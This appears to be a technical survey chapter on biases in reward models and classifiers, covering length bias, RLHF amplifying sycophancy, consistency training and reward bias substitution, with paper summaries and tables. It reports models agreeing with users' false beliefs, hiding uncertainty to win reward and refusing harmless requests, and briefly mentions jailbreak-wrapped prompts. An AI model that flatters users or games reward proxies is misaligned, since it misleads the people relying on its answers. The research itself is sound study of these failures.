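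*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model whose criteria can be inspected. The researchers turned Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 scoring criteria and used 89 of them in their experiments. The reward is a weighted sum of a language model's scores on these criteria, with initial weights fitted to AI preferences. The fitted weights rewarded sycophancy, so the researchers replaced that incentive with a penalty, which made the trained models much less sensitive to users' stated opinions. When trained on preference labels with a deliberate gender bias, ordinary reward models largely reproduced the bias, while the weighted criteria substantially reduced it.

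### Balancing preference data by length

Developers can also rebalance existing pairs by treating those in which the longer response won and those in which it lost as two groups. If the longer response won 60% of the time, weighting its wins by 0.83 and its losses by 1.25 would give both groups the same total weight, and a constant bonus for the longer response would no longer lower the loss. Example weights can lose their effect late in training, but this may matter less here than for classifiers, since reward models often train for only one pass over the data, as RRM did.

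Equalizing the two groups is not enough if the differences in length are larger in one of them. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) tested a stricter version, which sorts pairs by difference in length into bins of 10 tokens and requires the longer response to win as often as it loses in each bin. They compared this with Odin, which learns separate rewards for quality and length and discards the length reward, and with their own method, ALBM. All the reward models used the language model Vicuna-7B and WebGPT, a dataset of human preferences between answers to questions.

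| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation of reward with length | Errors where people chose the shorter response | Errors where people chose the longer response | Average response length of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.2% | 0.51 | 64.2% | 19.5% | 261 |
| Length-balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 37.2% | 44.3% | 125 |
| Odin | 57.9% | −0.07 | 39.1% | 45.1% | 206 |
| ALBM | 63.2% | −0.02 | 46.6% | 30.5% | 228 |

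Balancing led to fewer errors where people had chosen the shorter response but more than twice as many where they had chosen the longer one, and overall accuracy fell by 3 points. Bu and colleagues conclude that length legitimately matters for some questions, such as requests for a detailed explanation. The accuracy figures alone can't prove this, because the test labels come from the same kind of annotators as the training labels. If those annotators chose some responses only for their length, a reward model without that bias would also lose accuracy.

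The policy's responses had an average length of 198 before training with a reward model. Training with the length-balanced reward model shortened them to 125, so that model did more than remove an incentive to write longer responses. GPT-4o preferred the resulting policy to the standard one in 25% of comparisons and preferred the standard one in 45%. However, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that language models acting as judges, including GPT-4o, also have a length bias.

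ALBM lets the value of length depend on the prompt. It calculates the reward as

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + p(x)\, l(x,y)$$

where q is a quality score designed not to correlate with length, l is a length score, and p determines how much length should count for the prompt x. GPT-4o preferred ALBM's policy to the standard one by 37% to 28%. On other datasets and base models, ALBM was more accurate than length-balancing, but it was less accurate than standard training in three of four comparisons.

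Other methods correct a reward model's scores after training. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) adjusts more than 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on a single processor, and it changes strongly biased reward models the most. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fits a curve to the relation between length and reward instead of assuming a straight line. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found that one successful length penalty had the side effect of making a policy overconfident.

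### Biases in current reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested four recent reward models with high benchmark scores and an older DeBERTa-based one. To measure length bias, they used primary-school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct answer of similar length (171 words) and a padded correct answer (477 words). A reward model without length bias would choose each correct answer over the wrong one at the same rate.

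All five models failed this test. The older model favoured padding, while several newer ones penalized it and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a padded correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute the penalty to efforts to remove length bias from the newer models' training data. The penalty applies to padding in these mathematics answers, not to length in general. On RewardBench 2, which covers a wider range of tasks, rewards from Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models, still had a correlation of 0.27 with length.

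The reward models also gave higher scores to confident wording. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%. All five models scored a wrong answer higher without a hedge than with one, so training with them would reward a policy for hiding its uncertainty.

To test sycophancy, the researchers used only questions that a reward model got right when the user offered no opinion. They then added a right or wrong suggestion from the user. The table shows how often the reward model favoured the user's answer.

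| Reward model | When the user was wrong | When the user was right |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

Fein and colleagues also found that the position of an answer in a list affected its reward, and that rewards correlated weakly with the writing styles of particular language models.

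Their remedy edits the reward model's internal activations. For length, they take the average difference in activations between padded and concise correct answers, then remove the activations' component in that direction before the final layer calculates the reward. This reduced the biases for length, hedging and position, while average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed within a point of the original 70.1%. It did not work for sycophancy, where reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or had other drawbacks.

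In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) compared their own method, which edits only a reward model's final linear layer, with training on new pairs. They tested five existing reward models on three benchmarks where superficial features can mislead. Further training with RRM's procedure raised accuracy by 4.2, 4.8 and 4.6 points on average. Training on pairs that varied named features raised it by 2.0, 4.2 and 3.5 points, and editing the final layer raised it by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points. As with deep feature reweighting in image classifiers, much of the problem apparently lies in how the final layer weights the features. The researchers implemented both training methods themselves and applied them to finished reward models, so the comparison doesn't show how well those methods work from the start of training.

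### How optimization amplifies sycophancy

A slight preference for agreement in the reward can have a large effect on the policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse training that maximizes reward with a penalty for moving away from the original policy. The ideal solution is

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

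where β measures the optimization pressure and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Consider a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let p be the probability that the original policy agrees with it, m₁ the average of e^(βr) over agreeing responses, and m₀ the average over responses that correct the user. Optimization changes the probability of agreement by

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

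The policy therefore becomes more sycophantic on this prompt exactly when m₁ exceeds m₀. Under weak optimization, this happens when agreeing responses have the higher average reward.

That difference in reward can come directly from the annotators. If the Bradley-Terry model fits their preferences exactly, the difference in average reward equals

$$B = \mathbb{E}_{y_1, y_0}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

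where y₁ is an agreeing response and y₀ a correcting one. Suppose annotators choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in every such comparison. The difference is then ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If the original policy agrees 20% of the time and rewards are equal within each kind of response, the rate rises to 27% at β = 1, 65% at β = 5 and 94% at β = 10.

A majority preference for agreement does not always make B positive. If annotators choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine-tenths of comparisons, but only 1% of the time in the rest, B is slightly negative. Strong optimization can also reverse the direction, because a few agreeing responses with very high rewards can dominate m₁.

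Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on factual questions with an added user's mistaken belief or doubt about a correct answer. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with public reward models. On 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward. The researchers also sampled several responses from a policy and kept the one with the highest reward. As they drew more samples, sycophancy rose on these prompts and fell on the others. A policy was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before.

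They also derive the smallest correction that prevents an increase. It subtracts a penalty from the reward of every response that agrees with a false belief:

$$\lambda(x) = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the example with 60% agreement, a penalty of 0.41 keeps the rate at 20% at every β. Using the penalty in practice requires reliably detecting both false beliefs and agreement, and the policy may learn to exploit the detector's errors. The researchers have not tested the correction in training.

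Balancing the political or factual opinions in the prompts might not help, because annotators could favour agreement with users on both sides. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the same person writes the prompt and judges the responses, since that person may share the mistaken belief. If they are right, having different people judge the responses would reduce it. They also suggest using feedback from explicit rules or other models to avoid annotators' biases. But models may be worse judges than people here, since Bharadwaj and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet favoured the more sycophantic response about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

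## Paired prompts that teach language models to ignore a cue

A developer can correct a sycophantic policy directly instead of repairing the reward model. In consistency training, the developer adds an irrelevant cue to a prompt, such as "I think the answer is B", and trains the model to respond as it did without the cue. Adding the cue is a counterfactual edit that changes the proxy and keeps the target the same. The target is the model's own response to the original prompt, so nobody has to supply the correct answer.

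Telling a model to ignore the cue is much simpler but unreliable. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 for yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. Mentioning race and gender shifted the log-odds of "yes" by an average of 3.85. Telling the model to ignore this information increased the shift to 4.64, and asking what it would have decided without the information increased it to 9.24. In disputes between the user and someone else, GPT-4.1 tended to favour the user, but when told not to be sycophantic it tended to favour the other side.

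### Matching the outputs

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo in three steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its response y.
2. Add a remark in which the user suggests one of the options, chosen at random.
3. Fine-tune the model to give the recorded response to the altered prompt.

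If x is the original prompt, x′ the prompt with the cue, and θ₀ the parameters before training, the loss is

$$-\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x', y_{<t}), \qquad y \sim \pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)$$

The random choice in step 2 means that the user is sometimes right. If the user were always wrong, the model could learn to avoid whatever option the user suggests.

The researchers used 10,000 such examples, half of them with written reasoning, and mixed in an equal number of ordinary instructions. They also trained a control model on its own responses without adding any cues. To measure a cue's effect, they pointed it at a wrong option and calculated how much more often the model chose that option than without the cue. For "Are you sure?" and for answer order, they counted how often the answer changed. The table gives these effects in percentage points, on datasets not used in training.

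| Cue | Before training | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Wrong answer already in the model's own reply | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| Same question shown earlier with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Black square that marked correct answers in earlier examples | 52 | 34 | 21 |
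| Outcome of a bet, when the question is whether it was worth taking | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Order of two answers to compare | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight cues not used in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

Training reduced the effect of the user's suggestion by 86% and that of the other cues by an average of 37%. About a third of the 37% reduction also appeared in the control model, so that part came from further training on the model's own responses. The reduction varied among the other cues, and Chua and colleagues found no obvious pattern. Training did not change the effect of answer order, perhaps because this cue adds no text for the model to ignore. The method also can't target answer order directly, since every list of answers has some order.

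Varied wording helped, as varied edits did for classifiers. The researchers used 64 paraphrases of the user's suggestion. When they used only one wording, the average reduction on the other cues was 20%. But the model did not become more consistent in general. When the researchers paraphrased the questions themselves, its answers varied slightly more than before training.

### Matching the activations

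Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared this method with one that acts on the model's internal state while it reads the prompt. Let h be the activation vector at layer l and token t. Activation consistency training minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\Big[\big\|h_{\theta,t,l}(x') - h_{\theta_0,t,l}(x)\big\|^2\Big]$$

The second term stays fixed, so training moves the activations for the prompt with the cue towards those for the original prompt. The average covers only the tokens that both prompts share at the end, because training on all positions was unstable. If the cue comes at the very end of a prompt, the loss therefore applies to few tokens.

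The researchers first checked whether matching activations could work. They copied the activations from the original prompt into a small model, Gemma 2 2B, while it processed the prompt with the cue. This raised the share of questions on which the model avoided the user's wrong suggestion from 49% to 86%. Copying the activations at a single layer raised the share to only 65%.

The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Direct preference optimization trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In each pair, the preferred response came from the original prompt and the rejected one from the prompt with the cue.

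| Training | Avoided the user's wrong suggestion | Accuracy without a suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 90.3% |
| Matching outputs | 89.2% | 89.1% |
| Matching activations | 86.7% | 87.8% |
| Direct preference optimization | 73.0% | 89.6% |
| Fine-tuning on responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.4% | 66.4% |

Gemini already avoided most wrong suggestions. Its gains were small, and the gain from matching activations was within the margin of error. Gemma 3 27B rose from 67.8% to about 80% with either method, with no loss of accuracy.

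Irpan and colleagues also tested harmful requests wrapped in text meant to bypass a model's refusals. Both methods made the models refuse more of these requests. Matching outputs usually had the larger effect, but it also made Gemini more likely to refuse harmless requests that looked dangerous.

### Using the model's own responses

The researchers generate new responses with the model they are about to train because old responses may follow guidelines that the developer has since changed, or may come from a weaker model whose mistakes the new one would copy. The drop to 66.4% accuracy in the table supports the concern about weaker models, but GPT-3.5 Turbo was a much older model than Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the experiments on harmful requests, the old responses came from the previous generation of models and sometimes worked better than new ones, although they still gave MMLU accuracy 0.5 to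 1.6 points lower.

Using a model's own responses as training targets can also reinforce the model's flaws. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, made models sycophantic before applying the two methods. They fine-tuned the models on arithmetic problems in which the user's proposed answer was always right and the model confirmed it, and the models then confirmed wrong answers too. Matching activations increased sycophancy by an average of 18.8 points, and only 2 of 20 runs reduced it. Matching outputs increased it by 10.0 points, though 7 of 20 runs reduced it.

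Africa and Mani explain that the target responses were often already sycophantic, whereas Irpan and colleagues started with models that usually behaved well without the cue. It is unclear how much sycophancy those targets could contain, since a problem without a suggestion contains nothing for the model to agree with. In a comparison of Llama models across several consistency methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in base models but barely changed in models that had already learned to follow instructions.

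They also planted an ordinary spurious correlation, between mentions of "ambiance" in restaurant reviews and the rating. The effect of consistency training varied from run to run. On average, reliance on the correlation fell by 13.2 points when the training matched outputs and rose by 9.5 points when it matched activations, but neither change was statistically significant.

### Cues that are right

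In the tests by Chua and Irpan and their colleagues, the cues named a wrong answer, so a model could do well by ignoring every cue. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) also tested cues that named the correct answer. They trained two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 1,213 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a user's suggestion. The suggestion was right in 239 cases.

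They compared four methods, including ones that match outputs, activations and attention. The attention method comes from *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026). It trains the model so that each attention head spreads its attention over the shared text similarly with and without the cue. To do this, it minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) between the head's two attention distributions.

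The fourth method, rate matching, uses reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 128 times with the cue and 128 times without it. If p̂ and p_ref are the shares of answers that name the suggested option with and without the cue, an answer given with the cue earns the reward

$$-(\hat{p}-p_{\text{ref}})(y-\hat{p})$$

where y is 1 if the answer names that option and 0 otherwise. Suppose the cue raises the share from 20% to 60%. An answer that names the suggested option then earns −0.16, and any other answer earns +0.24.

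The next table shows how often a cue for a wrong option made the model choose that option, as a percentage of the questions it answered correctly without a cue.

| Training | Gemma, trained cue | Gemma, five other cues | Llama, trained cue | Llama, five other cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 54.6 | 55.5 | 42.1 |
| Matching outputs | 11.6 | 42.1 | 35.0 | 42.1 |
| Matching activations | 24.1 | 47.9 | 23.6 | 32.6 |
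| Matching attention | 25.7 | 48.6 | 27.4 | 34.8 |
| Matching rates | 9.1 | 28.2 | 4.2 | 18.8 |

All four methods reduced the effect of the cue used in training, but transfer to new kinds of cue was weaker. Gautam and colleagues had reported that matching attention cut the cue's effect on held-out data to about 2% of its original size. Gupta and colleagues explain that this test used new questions but kept the cue wordings from training, so it did not measure that transfer.

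The researchers tested whether the models could tell good suggestions from bad ones by taking questions that a model answered wrongly without a cue and suggesting either the correct answer or another wrong one. Before training, Gemma followed the correct suggestion 62% of the time and the wrong one 57%. After training with matched outputs, the figures were 6% and 5%. For Llama with matched activations, the rate fell from 66% to 18% for correct suggestions and from 57% to 15% for wrong ones. Across all methods, the drop for correct suggestions was between 2 points smaller and 7 points larger than the drop for wrong ones. The models barely distinguished correct suggestions from wrong ones before training, so training did not remove an existing skill, but it also did not teach them to make the distinction.

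The effect also depended on where the cue stood. The table shows by what percentage each method reduced the following of wrong suggestions.

| Training | Gemma, before the question | Gemma, end of prompt | Llama, before the question | Llama, end of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching outputs | 95.1 | 18.0 | 72.0 | −20.7 |
| Matching activations | 92.0 | 9.3 | 92.5 | 7.1 |
| Matching attention | 91.2 | 2.5 | 92.0 | 5.4 |
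| Matching rates | 92.4 | 38.2 | 97.3 | 61.5 |

The effect of rate matching on Llama depended least on position. On Gemma, the method looks more effective than it was because the model had become prone to answering D, which made it seem to resist suggestions of other letters. A stricter count showed a reduction of only 10% at the end of the prompt.

The training data cause part of this dependence. Gupta and colleagues put every cue first so that the activation loss would cover the whole question. When they instead varied the position, as Chua and colleagues had, matching outputs reduced the effect of cues at the end of the prompt by 93% on Gemma and 55% on Llama. But on Llama, the reduction for cues before the question fell from 72% to 38%.

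These models also still used the few attention heads that carry cues to the answer. Resetting those heads to their activations without the cue corrected 60–91% of the remaining errors, while resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%.

The study tested only two small models, which answered with a single letter, although Chua and colleagues designed their method for written reasoning. The researchers ran each method with its authors' settings, so differences between methods may partly reflect those settings. They had predicted that every method would make models follow correct suggestions less often, and this held in every run. They had not planned the same-question comparison beforehand.

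### What to hold fixed when the cue is informative

Moving a gull from water to a forest doesn't change the evidence about what kind of bird it is. A user's guess can be evidence about the answer, so adding it may change the best response even though the correct answer stays the same. Suppose the user is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the other K − 1 options at random. If p₀(a) is the probability the model gives to option a without the cue, and the user suggests option h, the updated probability is

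$$p(a \mid h) \;\propto\; p_0(a) \times \begin{cases} r & \text{if } a = h \\[2pt] \dfrac{1-r}{K-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If a question has four options and the user is right 80% of the time, the user's suggestion multiplies the odds of that option by 12. If the model gives A 50% and B 20%, and the user suggests B, B rises to 75%. If the model gives A 90% and B 4%, B rises to only 33% and A remains the best answer. A model that used suggestions well would follow them mainly when it was unsure.

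In Chua and colleagues' training data, the suggestion is random. With four options, r is then 25%, the odds do not change, and ignoring the user is the best policy. But real users usually do better than chance. Gupta and colleagues had the user suggest the correct answer on 239 training questions, and Gemma's own answer differed from the suggestion on 144 of them. On those 144, consistency training taught the model to reject a valid correction.

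Gupta and colleagues tried to fix this by changing the targets for output matching. One version sampled targets from the formula above. Another used the correct answers, replacing the model's wrong answer whenever the user was right and dropping the question when both were wrong. They counted a method as selective if correct suggestions lost at most half as much influence as wrong ones. On Gemma, correct suggestions lost 1.26 times as much influence as wrong ones with ordinary output matching, 1.45 times as much with the formula at r = 0.8, and 1.06 times as much with the correct answers. Both versions mostly weakened the influence of suggestions overall. A bare guess contains no reasoning for a model to check, so a selective model would have to rely on its confidence in its own answer.

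Whether a model should use a user's guess depends on what the user needs. Someone who asks for a second opinion already knows their own guess, and an answer that leans towards it is less useful as an independent check, so ignoring the guess is a reasonable target even if the user is often right. When the model has to act on the answer, it should use all the evidence, including the guess. In other tasks, the apparent cue is part of the instructions. After consistency training, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on tasks that required it to repeat a user's mistakes fell from 52.4% to 45.0%. Christian and Mazor measure bias as a departure from the answer a model gives without the information, but they also note that a fair decision sometimes requires knowing a person's circumstances.

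Another option is to reward correct answers instead of consistent ones. Gupta and colleagues cite *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026), which used reinforcement learning with cues that were right half the time and rewarded the correct answer whether the cue was right or wrong. The models kept their performance when the cue was right. Unlike consistency training, this method requires a correct answer for every training question.

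## When suppressing one proxy strengthens another

Most of the experiments so far involved a single proxy. Real data usually contain several, and a model that stops using one may do worse on examples where another proxy predicts the wrong answer.

### Cars with two proxies

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduces UrbanCars, a dataset built to test this. A model is meant to classify cars as "urban", such as sedans and hatchbacks, or "country", such as trucks and vans. The researchers pasted each car onto an urban or rural background beside another object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training set, the background and the object each independently match the car type 95% of the time. The supplement to the conference version, *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023), gives 4,000 training images per class, so both proxies are wrong in only 20 of the 8,000 images.

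The researchers then applied several remedies, using labels for one proxy or both. They report how far accuracy falls when a proxy is wrong, and the table converts these drops into percentage accuracies. The average uses the training proportions, as on Waterbirds.

| Method | Proxies labelled | Average | Only background wrong | Only object wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None in training | 97.6 | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
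| Group DRO | Background | 96.0 | 91.8 | 69.1 | 39.5 |
| Group subsampling | Background | 92.6 | 93.9 | 56.2 | 56.8 |
| Deep feature reweighting | Background | 97.4 | 87.6 | 83.8 | 38.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | 95.7 | 64.3 | 95.2 | 40.8 |
| Group subsampling | Object | 93.1 | 32.9 | 95.6 | 30.7 |
| Deep feature reweighting | Object | 97.4 | 78.3 | 88.8 | 32.5 |
| Group DRO | Both | 91.6 | 80.7 | 88.0 | 75.2 |
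| Group subsampling | Both | 71.1 | 66.4 | 70.8 | 64.8 |
| Deep feature reweighting | Both | 89.7 | 79.0 | 82.8 | 44.5 |

Every method given labels for one proxy improved accuracy on images where that proxy was wrong and lowered accuracy on images where only the other proxy was wrong. Group subsampling had the largest side effects. Balancing by background keeps about 800 images. The object still matches the car in about 95% of them, and the number of images where it doesn't match falls from 400 to about 40.

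Methods that infer groups from a model's mistakes had the same problem. After one epoch of standard training, the network's predictions agreed with the background on 82.6% of validation images and with the object on 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. Just Train Twice therefore corrected a different proxy depending on how long its first network trained. With one epoch, accuracy rose to 87.8% on images where only the background was wrong and fell to 82.6% on images where only the object was wrong. With two epochs, accuracy was 71.3% when only the background was wrong and 89.3% when only the object was wrong.

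Mixup, which trains on blends of two images, had no such side effects and slightly reduced the loss of accuracy in all three cases.

Li and colleagues also found a proxy that nobody had deliberately added to ImageNet, where many training photographs of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle. Adding a similar watermark to every validation image cut a standard ResNet50's overall accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4% but raised its accuracy on cartons by 40 percentage points.

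Correcting one proxy sometimes made another worse here too, but the evidence is weaker. In one experiment, retraining the last layer on images with altered textures reduced the loss of accuracy on such images from 69.4 to 64.0 points, but increased the watermark's boost to carton accuracy from 30 to 36 points. That increase is three of the 50 carton images in the validation set, and many other side effects on ImageNet were increases of less than 10%.

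### Lost support or greater reliance

Lower accuracy on images with a misleading object doesn't prove that the model relies more on the object. It may only have lost the help of the background. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, shows how this works in a linear model whose features are independent of each other within each class. If a feature matches the label with probability p in training, its strength is

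$$s = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

When the intended feature is right, the model's score for the correct class is

$$s_{\text{core}} + \sum_{\text{proxies that are right}} s_j \;-\; \sum_{\text{proxies that are wrong}} s_j$$

and the model answers correctly if this is above zero. Randomizing a proxy in the training data removes its term and leaves the others unchanged.

Suppose the bird's features match the label 90% of the time, the background 95% and a watermark 80%, which gives strengths of 2.20, 2.94 and 1.39. When only the background points to the wrong label, the score is 2.20 − 2.94 + 1.39 = 0.64, so the model is right. Randomizing the watermark lowers the score to −0.75, which makes the model wrong even though it gives the background the same weight as before.

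The results for group subsampling on UrbanCars are consistent with this account. With standard training, accuracy on images with a misleading object was 86.4% if the background was right and 28.4% if it was wrong. After balancing by background, it was about 56% with either background, which is between the two earlier figures, as expected if the model still gives the object about the same weight. After balancing by object, accuracy on images with a misleading background was only 31–33%, close to the bottom of the range under standard training. The network may have come to rely more on the background, or it may have learned less about cars from only 800 images.

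In Alavi's model, randomizing another proxy can lower accuracy on some groups but never on the worst one. Every remaining proxy is wrong in that group, so randomizing one removes a term that counts against the correct class. Randomizing every proxy isn't always necessary. In the example, randomizing only the background is enough, because the bird (2.20) then outweighs the watermark (1.39).

Alavi tested the theory on a version of Waterbirds with a second proxy, a watermark that matched the class 90% of the time. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

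| Proxy randomized in training | Only background wrong | Only watermark wrong | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 91.9 | 97.3 | 66.5 |
| Background | — | 93.5 | 93.4 |
| Watermark | 86.2 | — | 85.8 |
| Both | — | — | 98.2 |

One prediction failed in a test with four artificial proxies on photographs of cats and dogs. Accuracy should not have changed in groups where only randomized proxies were wrong, but it fell by 8.5 points. The network recognized the animals poorly and had relied on the other proxies to classify difficult images.

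### Correcting several proxies together

Labelling every known proxy reduced the losses on UrbanCars, but each added proxy leaves fewer examples for balancing the groups. Two proxies and two classes make eight groups. The smallest has about 10 training images, so group subsampling keeps only about 80 images in total, which probably explains its average accuracy of 71.1%. If a third independent proxy also matched the class 95% of the time, all three would mismatch it in only about one of the 8,000 images.

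Deep feature reweighting did poorly in this comparison even with both labels, but Alavi reports that it reached 86.9% worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. The difference may come from the data used to fit the last layer, since the validation set is balanced across all eight groups and the training set is not.

Edited images can supply the missing combinations, but one edit may interfere with another. For example, changing an image's texture can make a watermark stand out more. Li and colleagues therefore propose Last Layer Ensemble, which trains a separate final layer on each kind of edited image and another on the originals. Another classifier estimates which kind of change a new image shows, and the method uses that estimate to weight the final layers' predictions. The method requires knowing which proxies to edit, but it doesn't need labels for individual images.

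The method's accuracy on UrbanCars was 96.7% on average and 90.8% where both proxies were wrong. On ImageNet, it reduced reliance on watermarks, textures and backgrounds at the same time. Changing the background lowered accuracy by 3.8 points with the full method and by 5.1 points with a single final layer for all the edits.

Correcting only some of the proxies can leave a model relying heavily on the others. When Alavi used eight artificial proxies and randomized four, accuracy fell by 42.4 points on groups where only the other four were wrong. Faulty edits also did more damage when only some proxies were randomized. In the watermarked Waterbirds data with only the background randomized, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4% when 5% of the edits swapped in a bird of the other class but kept the original label.

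*MiMu* (2025), which presents another method for several proxies, describes the effects of how the proxies interact as unknown. A survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), warns that testing for known proxies can't show that a model has learned relevant features.

### Reward bias substitution

Correcting a reward model can have similar side effects, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. Suppose a reward model favours both long and confident responses. Hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" make a response longer and less confident, so the two preferences partly cancel out. If a developer removes the preference for length, nothing offsets the preference for confidence any more.

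A simplified version of their mathematical example has three features, each with a variance of 1:

$$r = a \cdot \text{length} + b \cdot \text{confidence} + w \cdot \text{quality}$$

Only quality matters to the developer. In the responses of the original policy, let ρ be the correlation between length and confidence and σ the correlation between length and quality, with no correlation between confidence and quality. If the features are normally distributed and β again measures optimization pressure, removing the length term changes the trained policy's averages by

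$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\beta a \rho, \qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}} = -\beta a \sigma$$

If longer responses tend to be less confident (ρ = −0.5), average confidence rises by 0.5βa even though its weight b in the reward model is unchanged. If longer responses also tend to be better, quality falls.

A developer can easily miss this when checking the correction on audit data (a fixed set of responses, such as a benchmark). Many corrections estimate the effect of length on the reward and subtract it. If the estimate comes from the audit data, then by construction no linear effect of length remains in that data. But training produces a policy whose responses differ from the audit data, and the correction may affect those responses differently.

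Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by comparing policies trained with the original and the corrected reward:

| Change in true quality | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

This definition of substitution counts any change in another spurious feature, even a decrease. In the paper's proof, ρ is positive, so removing the length term makes the second feature less common. Reversing the sign of ρ makes that feature more common instead, and the rest of the proof still holds.

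The outcome can also depend on the audit data. A correction estimated from human judgments may succeed where one estimated from a language model's judgments fails.

### What audit data can establish

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated only from audit data can always distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. They keep the audit data, reward model and correction fixed and change only the original policy. In the example above, ρ can be 0 or −0.5 and σ can be 0.5 or −0.5, which gives four policies with four different outcomes. Any audit score is the same for all four, even one that uses the true quality of each audit response.

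The result requires the audit data to differ from the original policy's responses. If the data come from that policy and β is known, the developer can reweight them to estimate what optimization will do. The estimate is unreliable if training favours responses that the original policy rarely produces. The theorem proves that misleading cases exist but does not establish how common they are.

Removing a feature usually changes the scale of the rewards, and accuracy scores don't measure this change either. Halving every reward, for example, leaves the ranking of responses unchanged but has the same effect on training as halving the optimization pressure.

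Under a second theorem, the developer can identify the outcome by also measuring the features and true quality in the responses of both trained policies. This follows almost directly from the definitions of the outcomes, which use those same measurements. The theorem assumes bounded rewards and features that can vary separately. It also requires a correct list of the spurious features and a reliable measure of true quality, which are harder to obtain.

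### A length penalty that reduced accuracy

To test for substitution in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and a recent Skywork reward model. They subtracted a penalty for each token:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}$$

They trained four models at each of three penalties, λ = 0, 4 and 8. Raising λ from 0 to 8 had these effects:

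| Measure | No penalty | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, which requires written answers | 56% | 41% |

Multiple-choice accuracy on MMLU did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed where they were before training, so the penalty caused the changes.

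The results meet the definition of harmful substitution, but they don't show that higher confidence caused the loss of accuracy. Accuracy may instead have fallen because shorter responses left less room to work out an answer, which would be closer to overcorrection. The experiment also used only one small policy and one reward model.

The researchers then tested two published corrections on five reward models, using each model to choose the best of several responses. One was the calibration method from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*. On AlpacaEval, it reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all prompts. But each choice is between responses to the same prompt, and within prompts the four most recent models now favoured shorter responses. For three of them, this preference was stronger than the original length bias. Results on AlpacaEval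 improved in two cases and got worse in two.

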